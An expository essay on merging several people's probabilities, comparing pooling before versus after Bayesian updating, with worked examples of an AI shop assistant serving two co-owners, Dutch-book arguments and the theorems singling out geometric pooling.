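# Pooling the beliefs of several principals before or after learning

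## What does it mean to pool beliefs before or after learning?

Opinion pooling merges several people's probabilities into a single set of probabilities for the group. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied it since at least the 1960s. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, mention a panel of climate experts that must give the government one compromise view, and a jury whose members disagree about the facts but must reach a verdict. An AI system that acts for several people has the same problem when they disagree about what is likely and it can take only one action.

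Because beliefs change as evidence comes in, a group has to choose when to merge them. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, consider a panel waiting for the outcome of an experiment, which can merge its opinions before or after it learns the outcome. A person's probabilities before the evidence are their prior, and those after it are their posterior. Wagner (2009), in *Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, describes the same two options for people who have all seen the same new evidence. *Pool-first* means merging the priors and then updating the merged prior, while *update-first* means updating each prior and then merging the posteriors. The choice also arises in machine learning. *LLM-Prior* (2025) merges several priors into one group prior for later Bayesian modelling, and recommends a merging rule partly because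 the order then makes no difference.

Suppose a shop has two co-owners and an AI assistant that answers its customers. The owners are the assistant's principals, the people it acts for. A shipment under way will arrive on time, arrive late or be lost, and a customer asks whether the shop can promise delivery by the due date. A kept promise earns the shop 9 pounds, a broken one costs it 11, and making no promise earns nothing. If the shipment has probability p of arriving on time, the promise is worth 9p − 11(1 − p) = 20p − 11 pounds on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.55. Both owners accept these stakes, but owner 1 trusts the carrier and owner 2 does not.

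### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a state or an event. A state is one full way things might turn out, and an event is a set of states. For the states on time, late and lost, in that order, owner 1 has credences (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and owner 2 has (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). A person's credence in an event is the sum of their credences in its states, so owner 1 gives 0.9 to the event that the shipment arrives at all, and owner 2 gives it 0.4. A person's credence function is the full set of their credences, and a profile is the list of everybody's credence functions at one time.

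Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise credences on learning something. In the simplest case the person learns for certain that some event E has happened. The new credence in any event A is then

C(A | E) = C(A and E) / C(E).

Suppose the carrier confirms that the shipment is not lost. Owner 1 drops the lost state and scales up the probabilities of the other two in proportion, so the probability of on time rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Owner 2 does the same, and their probability of on time rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

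A lot of evidence does not correspond to any event on which the group has a credence. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) gives the example of a group that has credences only about the weather and hears the radio forecast rain. The forecast is relevant, but no set of weather states amounts to "the radio forecasts rain", so the group has no event to put into the formula. Dietrich thinks this problem is worse for groups than for individuals, because a group can only have credences about events on which all its members have credences, and there may be few of those.

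The remedy is to go through the states and ask of each one how probable the evidence would be if that state were the true one. The resulting list is the likelihood, L. A person who learns evidence with likelihood L gives each state s the new credence

C(s | L) = C(s) × L(s) / [sum over all states t of C(t) × L(t)].

The update multiplies each credence by the likelihood of its state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Dietrich and List point out that learning an event is the limiting case in which the likelihood is 1 for every state inside the event and 0 for every state outside it.

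In the shop, the evidence is a tracking scan. The probability of this scan is 0.8 if the shipment will be on time, 0.4 if it will be late and 0.2 if it will be lost. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, because each assumes a different outcome. Only their ratios affect the answer, so (4, 2, 1) would give the same result. Multiplying owner 1's prior by these probabilities gives 0.48, 0.12 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.62, gives the posterior (0.774, 0.194, 0.032). For owner 2, the products are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.12, which sum to 0.32, so the posterior is (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). The scan has made both owners more hopeful, but they still disagree a good deal.

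The owners agree that the scan is four times as probable for a shipment that will be on time as for one that will be lost. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), also assumes that the members of the group share a likelihood for the data. Without this assumption, pool-first would be hard to describe, because nobody would know whose likelihood to apply to the merged prior.

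### Three pooling rules

A pooling rule is a function that turns any profile into one group credence function, written G. Most of the literature concerns three kinds of rule. Two of them use a non-negative weight wᵢ for each person i, and the weights sum to one.

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average:

G(s) = w₁C₁(s) + … + wₙCₙ(s).

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, illustrate weighted averaging with three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be eradicated by 2030 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the group's credence is 0.5. If the third epidemiologist does not work directly on polio, one might set the weights at 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which makes the group's credence 0.46.

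The *geometric pool*, which statisticians also call the logarithmic pool, replaces the sum with a product and the weights with exponents:

G(s) = k × C₁(s)^w₁ × … × Cₙ(s)^wₙ.

The factor k rescales the geometric averages so that they sum to one, since they usually sum to less. The epidemiologists' geometric average is 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 for its failure. These sum to 0.896, so rescaling raises the credence in eradication to 0.438/0.896, or 0.489.

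The *multiplicative pool* simply multiplies the credences and rescales:

G(s) = k × C₁(s) × … × Cₙ(s).

This is the geometric formula with every weight equal to one, so the weights sum to the number of people. The epidemiologists' products are 0.084 and 0.096, which give the group a credence of 0.467 in eradication.

The choice of rule hardly matters for these numbers, but it matters much more when people agree. If all three epidemiologists had said 0.7, the linear and geometric pools would also have been 0.7, while the multiplicative pool would have been about 0.93. Whether that higher figure is sensible depends on where the three opinions came from.

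If one person gives a state zero credence, the multiplicative pool also gives it zero, whatever everyone else thinks. The geometric pool does the same if that person has any weight. If every state gets zero from at least one person, nothing is left to rescale and neither pool is defined. Dietrich therefore restricts both pools to profiles in which at least one state gets non-zero credence from everyone. The shop owners all give some credence to each of the three states, so both pools are defined for them.

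None of this requires the owners to change their minds. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which the members take on as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they adopt only when acting as the group or when someone acts for them. The assistant needs a compromise, so Owner 2 can go on distrusting the carrier while the assistant acts on a probability that neither owner holds.

### Two routes round a square

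Dietrich draws the problem as a square, with the individuals' beliefs in the top row and the group's in the bottom row. Priors are on the left and posteriors on the right. Moving right means learning by Bayes' rule, and moving down means pooling. Two routes lead from the individual priors to the group's posterior. Pool-first goes down and then right, and update-first goes right and then down.

An assistant could naturally pool beliefs before or after learning. It might ask the owners for their credences on Monday, store the average, and apply Bayes' rule to it when the scan comes in on Tuesday. Or it might forward the scan to both owners, wait for their revised credences, and average those.

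With the equal-weight linear pool, the Monday average is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). Multiplying by the likelihood gives 0.28, 0.12 and 0.07, which sum to 0.47, so the pool-first probability of on time is 0.28/0.47, or 0.596. The update-first probability is the average of the owners' posteriors for on time, 0.774 and 0.25, which is 0.512.

| | Before the scan (on time, late, lost) | After the scan (on time, late, lost) |
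|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.774, 0.194, 0.032 |
| Owner 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 |
| Linear pool, pool-first | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.596, 0.255, 0.149 |
| Linear pool, update-first | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.512, 0.284, 0.204 |

The promise is worth making if its probability of success is above 0.55. An assistant that pools first makes the promise and expects to gain about 91 pence for the shop. An assistant that updates first would expect to lose about 76 pence by promising, so it declines. The owners, their priors, the scan, the weights and the pooling rule are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because how strongly each owner had expected to see such a scan affects the result only when the assistant pools first.

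### A group that looks like one Bayesian

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian, or order-invariant, if pooling first and updating first always give the same result when everyone learns the same evidence with the same likelihood. The statistician Albert Madansky named this property external Bayesianity in 1964, in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a paper from the American research institute RAND. He called it "external" because he proposed, as an axiom of group rationality, that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, who starts from a prior and revises it by Bayes' rule.

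Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (2017), describe how a group can fail this test, and the shop fails it in the same way. Suppose the outsider is a supplier who knows that the shop's pooled credences on Monday were (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and who reads the scan as the owners do. The supplier can work out that a single Bayesian with those credences would move to 0.596 for on time. If the assistant updates before pooling, the shop's credences on Tuesday are instead 0.512 for on time and 0.204 for lost. The two were equal on Monday, and their ratio is now about 2.5 to one, although both owners think the scan favours on time over lost by four to one. To the supplier it looks as if the shop has underrated its own evidence, even though neither owner has.

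Pooling first removes that oddity, because the shop's pooled belief now updates by Bayes' rule. But the result, 0.596, is not the average of what the owners believe on Tuesday. If the group's opinion is defined as the average of its members' opinions, the assistant is no longer acting on it.

An outsider may need to know a group's credence for practical reasons. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company whose products have injured people, and whose board is liable if its credence that this would happen was above some threshold. Someone has to derive the board's credence from the directors' credences and the evidence they had. If the pooling rule gives different results depending on whether the credences are pooled before or after updating on that evidence, the board might be liable under one order and not the other. Elkin and Pettigrew think this sort of arbitrariness could well undermine the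 claim against the board. They add that the order could matter even if both results were above the threshold, because a higher credence would plausibly deserve a more severe rebuke.

Externally Bayesian pooling is also practical, because the group's members need not meet again after the data are in. Faria and Smith (1997) make this point in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, repeating a remark of Genest's. The shop's assistant could update its stored pool overnight and know that questioning the owners again would have given the same result.

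Some writers go further and treat the property as more or less what people mean by a good group decision, as *Group decision support systems implement Bayesian rationality* (1990) does. That seems too strong. Looking like one Bayesian depends on how the group's opinion changes over time, and a group can update its opinion flawlessly after starting from a foolish one.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about goals

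As Stewart and Ojea Quintana present it, Madansky's idea concerns groups with common interests. The shop fits because both owners accept the same figures of 9 pounds and 11 pounds. In Bayesian decision theory, as Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) summarize it in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, a decision maker assigns probabilities to the states of the world and, independently, utilities that measure how good each outcome would be. The decision maker then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Two people can therefore disagree about an action because their probabilities differ or because their utilities differ.

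Suppose the owners shared a credence of 0.6 that the shipment would arrive on time, but owner 2 cared more about the shop's reputation and counted a broken promise as a loss of 21 pounds. Owner 2's threshold would then be 21/30, or 0.7, against owner 1's 0.55. Owner 1 would want to promise and owner 2 would not, even though they agreed about the shipment. A further scan might push the shared credence above 0.7 or below 0.55, so that they agreed on what to do that day, but it would give neither owner a reason to value the shop's reputation differently.

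Recent work on AI assistants with several users has mostly dealt with this second kind of conflict. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within limits set by the users' authority and rules on who may see what. Each user in the model has a utility function, a level of authority and private information, but no credence function. In one test scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it, and the agent has to decide whose instruction to follow. Pooling probabilities would not help, because the two requests conflict whatever the facts are. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers principals who differ in both beliefs and goals, which makes the two hard to merge separately.

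## Why does averaging give different answers in the two orders, and what does that cost?

The shop's assistant reaches 0.596 in one order and 0.512 in the other because updating a linear pool changes the weights inside it. Take the simple case in which everyone learns that an event E has happened. For any event A, Bayes' rule applied to the pool G gives

G(A | E) = [w₁C₁(A and E) + … + wₙCₙ(A and E)] / [w₁C₁(E) + … + wₙCₙ(E)].

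A person's credence in "A and E" is their credence in E times their credence in A given E. Putting that product into the numerator turns the whole expression into an average of posteriors:

G(A | E) = v₁C₁(A | E) + … + vₙCₙ(A | E), where vᵢ = wᵢCᵢ(E) / [w₁C₁(E) + … + wₙCₙ(E)].

Pooling first and then learning E gives a weighted average of the principals' posteriors, with each principal's new weight proportional to their old weight times the credence they gave E before learning it. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, credits this result to a 1968 book by Howard Raiffa. This order moves weight towards the principals who expected E more strongly. Updating first averages the same posteriors but keeps the old weights.

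If the evidence comes as a likelihood, Cᵢ(E) becomes the sum of Cᵢ(s) × L(s) over all states, which is the probability that person i gave to the evidence. For the tracking scan, this sum was 0.62 for owner 1 and 0.32 for owner 2, so equal weights become 0.62/0.94 and 0.32/0.94, or 0.66 and 0.34. Averaging the owners' posteriors with these weights gives 0.66 × 0.774 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.596, which is the pool-first answer.

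With two principals, a little algebra gives the size of the gap. The pool-first credence in A minus the update-first credence is

w₁w₂ × [C₁(E) − C₂(E)] × [C₁(A | E) − C₂(A | E)] / G(E).

For the shop this is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.524 / 0.47, or 0.084. The gap is zero only if one person has all the weight, or both gave the evidence the same probability, or both have the same posterior for A. Pettigrew attributes this list to Madansky's 1964 paper.

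Shifting the weights can seem sensible. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who wonder whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thought Sugar had very likely won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Once they learn from a newspaper that Sugar did win, Daniel has the better track record, so it seems natural to give him more weight.

The shift can also be drastic. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, the economist Yang (2024) imagines two experts on a disease outbreak. Alice gives 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob still thinks it is severe. Averaging their posteriors equally gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2, but updating the average of their priors gives it only 1/11, because Alice had thought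 an outbreak a tenth as likely as Bob had. Yang thinks it reasonable for someone consulting them as experts to trust Alice less, but concedes that this might be unfair to her if the decision maker is acting on behalf of Alice and Bob, as the shop's assistant is for its principals.

### Why no choice of fixed weights helps

One might hope to find some special set of weights for which the two orders always agree. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, give a short proof that only a dictatorship will do. Suppose a group always applies the same weights to its members' current credences, and the two orders agree for every profile and every event that the members might learn. Then the group's credence in "A and E" must equal its credence in E times the average of the members' posteriors for A:

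w₁C₁(A | E)C₁(E) + … + wₙCₙ(A | E)Cₙ(E) = [w₁C₁(A | E) + … + wₙCₙ(A | E)] × G(E).

Suppose any member j with nonzero weight raises their credence in A given E by some amount d, while everything else stays the same, including everybody's credence in E. The left side goes up by wⱼ × d × Cⱼ(E) and the right side by wⱼ × d × G(E). The two sides were equal before and must still be equal, so Cⱼ(E) = G(E). This has to hold for every profile, so the group's credence in E must match j's whatever the other members think of E, which is possible only if j has all the weight.

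The proof needs at least three states. Two must lie inside E so that people can differ in their credence in A given E, and one must lie outside E so that they can differ in their credence in E. With only two states, learning an event either reveals the true state or teaches the group nothing.

### The sure loss at Acme Corp

Russell and colleagues also show how the mismatch can cost a group money. The board of an imaginary company, Acme Corp, is considering an anvil factory that would earn $10,000 if it succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. Half the directors give it a 2/3 chance of success and half give it 1/3. They all want to maximise expected profit and agree to act on the plain average of whatever credences they hold at the time. That average is 1/2, so the factory has an expected loss of $500 and they turn it down.

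They also turn down a balloon factory with the same costs and rewards, whose outcome will become clear a year after that of the anvils. The directors who favour anvils give balloons a 1/3 chance, and those who doubt anvils give balloons 2/3. All the directors think the two outcomes are independent.

A stockbroker then offers the board a bet that costs 20 thousand dollars and pays back 37 thousand if exactly one of the factories succeeds. A director who favours anvils assigns probability 2/3 × 2/3 to only anvils succeeding and 1/3 × 1/3 to only balloons succeeding, for a total of 5/9. The other bloc swaps the two terms and gets the same total. The average is therefore also 5/9, the expected profit is about 560 dollars, and the board takes the bet with every director in favour.

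A year later the anvils fail. The stockbroker offers a hedge that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloons fail too. The news about anvils has not changed any director's mind about balloons, so the average is still 1/2. The hedge has an expected profit of $500, so the board takes it. If the anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a hedge at the same price that paid out if the balloons succeeded. The table gives Acme's net result in thousands of dollars.

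| Anvils | Balloons | First bet | Hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | −20 | +19 | −1 |
| Succeed | Fail | +17 | −18 | −1 |
| Fail | Succeed | +17 | −18 | −1 |
| Fail | Fail | −20 | +19 | −1 |

Acme loses a thousand dollars whatever happens, though no director acting alone would have faced a sure loss. A director who favours anvils would buy the hedge if the anvils failed, but would refuse it if they succeeded, and would then hold a first bet with a 2/3 chance of paying out. The reverse is true for a director who doubts anvils. The board's mistake can be found with the reweighting identity. Updating the original average after the anvils failed would have raised the doubters' weight from 1/2 to 2/3, because they had given that failure a probability of 2/3, against 1/3 for the other bloc. The doubters also believe in balloons, so the updated average would have given balloons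 a 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 chance of success, and the board would have refused a hedge that paid out only 4/9 of the time. The board relied on that 5/9 when it bought the first bet, but acted on 1/2 a year later.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The bettor finds each bet acceptable, but together the bets guarantee a loss. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), the philosopher David Lewis proved that anyone who follows an update rule other than conditioning on the evidence is open to a Dutch book in certain natural learning situations.

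The shop is open to one too. Suppose that on Tuesday the carrier will report whether the shipment is lost. On Monday the owners' average gives 0.65 to its arriving at all and 0.35 to its arriving on time, so its credence in on time given arrival is 0.35/0.65, or 0.538. But if the carrier confirms arrival and the assistant re-averages, it will act on the average of 0.667 and 0.25, which is 0.458. Suppose also that the assistant will buy or sell any bet at the price its current credence makes fair. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

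1. On Monday the bookmaker sells the shop a ticket for £53.85 that pays £100 if the shipment is on time, with a full refund if it is lost.
2. On the same day the bookmaker sells it a second ticket for £5.21 that pays £8.01 if the shipment arrives at all.
3. If the shipment does arrive, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back on Tuesday for £45.83.

If the shipment is lost, the shop gets its refund on the first ticket and loses the £5.21 it paid for the second. If the shipment arrives, the shop loses about £8.01 on the first ticket and wins £8.01 on the second. These cancel, so it is still down the £5.21 it paid for the second ticket.

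### How much does the sure loss prove?

The objection that nobody is out there to exploit the group is weaker when the group has a published rule. Christensen (1996) reports the general form of this complaint about Dutch book arguments, which is that no clever bookmaker knows a person's degrees of belief and can force them to bet. But the stockbroker needs to know only the board's policy and the directors' opinions, and nothing special about anvils or balloons. Russell and colleagues point out that the policy would commit the board to both bets even if she announced her plan in advance. Someone who could ask the shop's assistant for prices before and after each report wouldn't need to know the owners' separate credences. Dietrich adds that when only some members of a group see the evidence, the exploiter could be one of them.

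Re-averaging can also waste money when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the tracking scan example, suppose the shop can promise delivery only if it reserves a courier on Monday for 20 pence. Monday's average gives the favourable scan a probability of 0.47. If the assistant updated that average on a favourable scan, the promise would be worth 91 pence, so the reservation looks worth about 43 pence and the assistant pays for it. If the scan is unfavourable, the promise isn't worth making in either order. If it is favourable, the assistant re-averages, gets 0.512, and declines to promise, so the shop loses the 20 pence whatever the scan shows.

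An assistant that foresaw its own behaviour would not reserve the courier, and an Acme board that foresaw what it would do with the hedge could refuse the first bet. This avoids the loss, but the board would give up a bet that every director values at about 560 dollars solely to protect itself from its own later decisions.

A deeper objection is that a sure loss need not be a sign of irrationality. In 1991 Christensen compared a person who changes credences over time with two people who disagree, from whom a bookmaker can always profit. Owner 1 would pay up to 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the shipment is on time, and owner 2 would sell the same ticket for anything over 10 pence, so a bookmaker could buy it from owner 2 and sell it to owner 1 for more. Nobody would call the owners irrational, since people are allowed to disagree. The comparison works less well for a group that shares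 its money. When the bookmaker profits from two separate people, each has made a bet they consider good. When Acme loses a thousand dollars, every director can see that the company would have done better not to bet, and profit is all they care about.

Yang accepts that re-averaging leaves a decision maker open to a Dutch book but doesn't count this as a flaw in linear pooling, because priors can contain information about the experts' credibility that posteriors leave out. That explains why the two orders can reasonably give different answers, but a group that acts on one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, as Acme did, is still exposed to a sure loss. The loss depends on acting at both times, so if the shop's assistant makes a single decision after all the evidence is in, nobody can guarantee it a loss this way, whichever order it uses.

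### Averaging once and then updating

Acme got into trouble by averaging again after the anvils failed, which a group can avoid. Under the Fixed Prior rule that Russell and colleagues describe, the group chooses one credence function at the start and from then on only conditions it on evidence. That function could be the average of the members' priors, one member's prior, or a prior picked by lot. If Acme had fixed the average of its directors' priors, it would have taken the first bet and refused either hedge. If it had fixed a prior that gave each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, it would have refused the first bet, even though every director wanted it. With either prior, the board could not suffer a sure loss, because it would update like a single Bayesian.

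In exchange, the group's credences no longer depend only on what its members currently think. Suppose the two owners of a second shop have seen no scan, but have the same credences today as the first shop's owners reached after seeing one. If the second shop starts its pool today, its credence in on-time delivery is 0.512. The first shop, which fixed its average on Monday, has a credence of 0.596. As a result, one shop's assistant promises delivery and the other's doesn't. The group has to give up the assumption that members' current credences determine the group's, which Dietrich describes as the usual one in the field. A group that gives it up can still average its members' priors, although Dietrich calls the failure to condition a "death penalty" for averaging.

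The date of the first average therefore matters a great deal. If the owners had hired their assistant on Tuesday, the fixed prior would have been the average of their posteriors. Choosing when to start thus means choosing whether to pool before or after the scan, and the Dutch book argument doesn't help with that choice. The stored prior also doesn't change if an owner finds a mistake in their reasoning or sells their share to somebody with different opinions. The group would have to revise the prior to account for such changes, and an outsider who could predict the revision might be able to exploit it.

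How the group takes in evidence also matters. In Russell and colleagues' version, the group conditions on whatever all its members are certain of. The tracking scan makes nobody certain of anything, so this version would leave the shop's credence in on-time delivery at 0.35, even though both owners now think it more likely. An assistant can avoid this by applying the scan's likelihood to the stored average, but it has to receive the scan itself, because it can't infer what happened from which states the owners have ruled out.

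By the reweighting identity, a group that averages once and then conditions always holds some average of its members' current credences, with weights that change as evidence arrives, as long as all members update on the same evidence. The assistant could store Monday's pool, or store the two principals' weights and multiply each by the probability that principal gave to each new piece of evidence. Pettigrew, who defends linear pooling on grounds of accuracy, prefers the second description. He rejects the claim that the weights stay the same when evidence arrives, because it usually cannot be true together with three others: that individuals should condition on evidence, that groups should too, and that group credences are always a linear pool.

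The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that the weights then move too fast. In an example that Pettigrew discusses, two polling experts, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate over long careers and begin with equal weights. Ann gives a probability of 0.8 to a proposition that turns out to be true, and Nate gives it 0.2. This one result cuts Nate's weight from 0.5 to 0.2. If Ann then gives 0.9 to a second proposition and Nate gives it 0.1, the group's credence is 0.74, so Nate's long record counts for little.

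Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but replies that the shift is easily undone. If the next truth they learn is one to which Nate gave 0.8 and Ann 0.2, their weights are equal again. He also compares the experts to two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After 500 heads and 500 tails the two are equally probable, and one more head still moves them to 0.2 and 0.8. The comparison works if each expert's weight is the probability that this expert has the chances exactly right. It is less convincing for two good but fallible forecasters, because one miss after a thousand predictions is little evidence of which of them will do better next time. It is even more doubtful for principals, since an owner's weight may reflect their share of the business rather than their skill at forecasting.

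### When the order hardly matters

The two orders give the same result if everyone gave the evidence the same probability, because the weights then stay the same. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning process on this exception, in which the group learns only propositions from a "common ground" whose probabilities the members already agree on. In the paper's example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to that claim being true together with a second one, that the country needs new policies to attract skilled immigrants. When they learn that the first claim is true, their credences in the second become 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429, which average 0.667. Pooling first gives 0.467/0.7, which is also 0.667. Gordienko and colleagues prove that the members still agree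 on the common ground after each step, so the group can repeat the process.

Yang considers pooling rules that respect certain kinds of unanimity among the experts. Yang shows that, with at least four states, the linear pools are the only such rules for which the two orders agree whenever the experts gave the evidence the same probability.

The exception seldom helps people who share a likelihood, as the shop's owners do. If the only possible states were on time and not on time, the probability each owner gave to a scan would depend only on their credence in on time. The two owners would then agree about the scan only if they agreed about the shipment or the scan was uninformative. With more states, differences in their credences can cancel out, but people who disagree about a question will generally also disagree about how likely the evidence is.

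The gap also closes when the posteriors converge, as they usually do with a lot of shared evidence. Suppose the carrier sends several scans like the first, each independent of the others given the shipment's true state. The table shows the resulting credences that the shipment is on time, and owner 1's weight when the assistant pools first.

| Scans | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Update-first | Pool-first | Owner 1's weight |
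|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.596 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.471 | 0.676 | 0.783 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.681 | 0.810 | 0.891 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.909 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.86 |

The gap grows from 0.084 after one scan to 0.108 after two before it shrinks, so a little more evidence can increase the difference that the order makes. But after two scans both answers are above the shop's threshold of 0.55, so the assistant promises delivery either way and the larger gap does no harm. The order changes what the assistant does only when the threshold falls between the two answers, which can happen even if the gap is small.

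The weights never become equal again. They approach six to one, the ratio of the owners' original credences in "on time", but by then the owners agree so closely that the weights make almost no difference. This agreement depends on both owners initially giving the true state some credence. If owner 2 had given "on time" a credence of zero, no number of scans would have changed that. Update-first could then never give "on time" more than 0.5, while pool-first would move nearly all the weight to owner 1 and approach certainty.

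## Which pooling rules give the same answer in either order?

Averaging with fixed weights fails because shared evidence shifts the weights inside the pool. The geometric pool avoids this as long as its weights sum to one, and the proof takes one line. Under update-first, each person multiplies their credence in state s by the likelihood L(s) before the assistant pools. The product inside the geometric formula is then

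[C₁(s)L(s)]^w₁ × … × [Cₙ(s)L(s)]^wₙ = C₁(s)^w₁ × … × Cₙ(s)^wₙ × L(s)^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

When the weights sum to one, the last factor is L(s), so the right-hand side is the pooled prior times the likelihood, which is what pool-first produces. Each person also rescales their own posterior, but this divides all their credences by the same number, so it makes no difference once the assistant rescales the pool.

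In the shop, the equal-weight geometric averages on Monday are 0.245, 0.3 and 0.245, which rescale to (0.310, 0.380, 0.310). Multiplying by the scan's likelihood gives 0.248, 0.152 and 0.062, which rescale to (0.537, 0.329, 0.134). If the assistant instead waits for the owners' posteriors, their geometric averages are 0.440, 0.269 and 0.110, which rescale to the same (0.537, 0.329, 0.134). In either order, 0.537 is below the threshold of 0.55, so the assistant declines to promise delivery.

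The weights have to sum to one because the scan's likelihood otherwise ends up with the wrong exponent. For two inputs that count equally, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out, that means a weight of one half each. The multiplicative pool gives each owner a weight of one, so updating first counts the scan twice. It puts the probability of on time at 0.696, against 0.5 for pooling first. (Evidence that only rules states out is an exception, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.)

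### Every order-invariant rule

It is harder to say whether any other rules give the same answer in either order. In 1986, Genest and colleagues characterised all the rules that do. If there are finitely many states and every principal gives each state nonzero credence, a single substitution is enough to find these rules.

Suppose a rule is order-invariant, and imagine evidence whose likelihood is inversely proportional to owner 2's credences. Those were (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on Monday, so the likelihoods would be in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. This evidence would leave owner 2 with a credence of 1/3 in every state and move owner 1 to (0.837, 0.140, 0.023). Let H be the group credence function that the rule assigns to this new pair of opinions. Updating Monday's pool on the same evidence has to give H as well. Monday's pool must therefore be H with the evidence taken out again, which means multiplying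 H by owner 2's credences and rescaling:

G(s) = k × C₂(s) × H(s).

For the equal-weight geometric pool, H is (0.635, 0.259, 0.106), and multiplying it by (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and rescaling gives back (0.310, 0.380, 0.310). An order-invariant rule must give the same answer in both orders for any evidence that might come in, so the argument works even if nobody receives this evidence.

The same method works for a group of any size. Dividing everyone's credences by those of one member, and rescaling, turns any profile into one in which that member is uniform, meaning they give every state the same credence. The rule's results for those profiles therefore determine its results for all the others. Conversely, any choice of a positive H for each profile in which owner 2 is uniform gives an order-invariant rule when G is defined by the formula above. This is because shared evidence multiplies C₂(s)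 by L(s) but leaves the ratios between the owners' credences unchanged up to a constant factor, so H doesn't change.

Order-invariance still permits many different rules. Dietrich and List put two profiles in the same class if some shared evidence would lead from one to the other. The owners' opinions on Monday and on Tuesday, for example, are in the same class. Once a rule has assigned group credences to one profile, order-invariance fixes them for the rest of its class but does not constrain them in any other class. A rule could use the geometric pool in one class, adopt owner 2's credences in another, and still be order-invariant.

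### What singles out the geometric pool

A further condition has to link the classes together. In the theorem that Genest published in 1984, it is that the group's credence in a state must depend only on the members' credences in that same state, apart from the final rescaling. The dependence must also take the same form for every state, so that

G(s) = k × P(C₁(s), …, Cₙ(s))

for some function P. Statisticians call this a likelihood principle. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) traces the name to the idea of treating each opinion as if it were a likelihood, so that the merged likelihood at a point depends only on the individual likelihoods there. As Faria and Smith summarise the theorem, it applies when the states form a continuum, such as all possible arrival times. The only order-invariant rules of this kind are then dictatorships and geometric pools with non-negative weights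 that sum to one.

The source of the powers is easier to see with finitely many states and positive credences. Suppose the shop adds a fourth state, in which the shipment arrives damaged, and the port then sends a report that bears only on whether the shipment is damaged or lost. The report is equally probable whether the shipment will be on time or late, so neither owner changes their ratio of on time to late. But each owner's credences in on time and late may both go up or down, by a factor that differs between the owners because it depends on their earlier credences in damage and loss.

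Order-invariance requires the group's ratio of on time to late to stay the same too. Under Genest's condition, this ratio is P(credences in on time) / P(credences in late), and the report has rescaled all the credences in this formula. The group's ratio can therefore depend only on each owner i's ratio of on time to late, rᵢ, so it is some function f(r₁, r₂).

Now let qᵢ be owner i's ratio of late to lost. Each owner's ratio of on time to lost is rᵢ × qᵢ, and the group's ratios must multiply in the same way:

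f(r₁q₁, r₂q₂) = f(r₁, r₂) × f(q₁, q₂).

So if doubling owner 1's ratio multiplies the group's ratio by some number, doubling it again must multiply the group's ratio by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the equation into Cauchy's functional equation, g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), whose continuous solutions are linear. The function f is therefore a product of powers, r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂, which is the geometric pool. Shared evidence that doubles both owners' ratios must also double the group's, so 2^(w₁ + w₂) = 2 and the weights sum to one.

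The argument needs a regularity condition to rule out erratic solutions to Cauchy's equation, which nobody can write down explicitly. Dietrich, whose proofs use the same equation, assumes that small changes in the members' credences never make the group's credences jump. The 1986 theorem needs only the weaker assumption that P is measurable.

With a fourth state, the port's report can rescale the two owners' credences by unrelated factors. With only three, evidence that didn't distinguish on time from late could only move both owners' credences in those two states in the same direction. The 1986 theorem likewise assumes that the states divide into at least four non-negligible parts.

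That theorem also lets P differ from state to state, and the result is a slightly larger family:

G(s) = k × g(s) × C₁(s)^w₁ × … × Cₙ(s)^wₙ.
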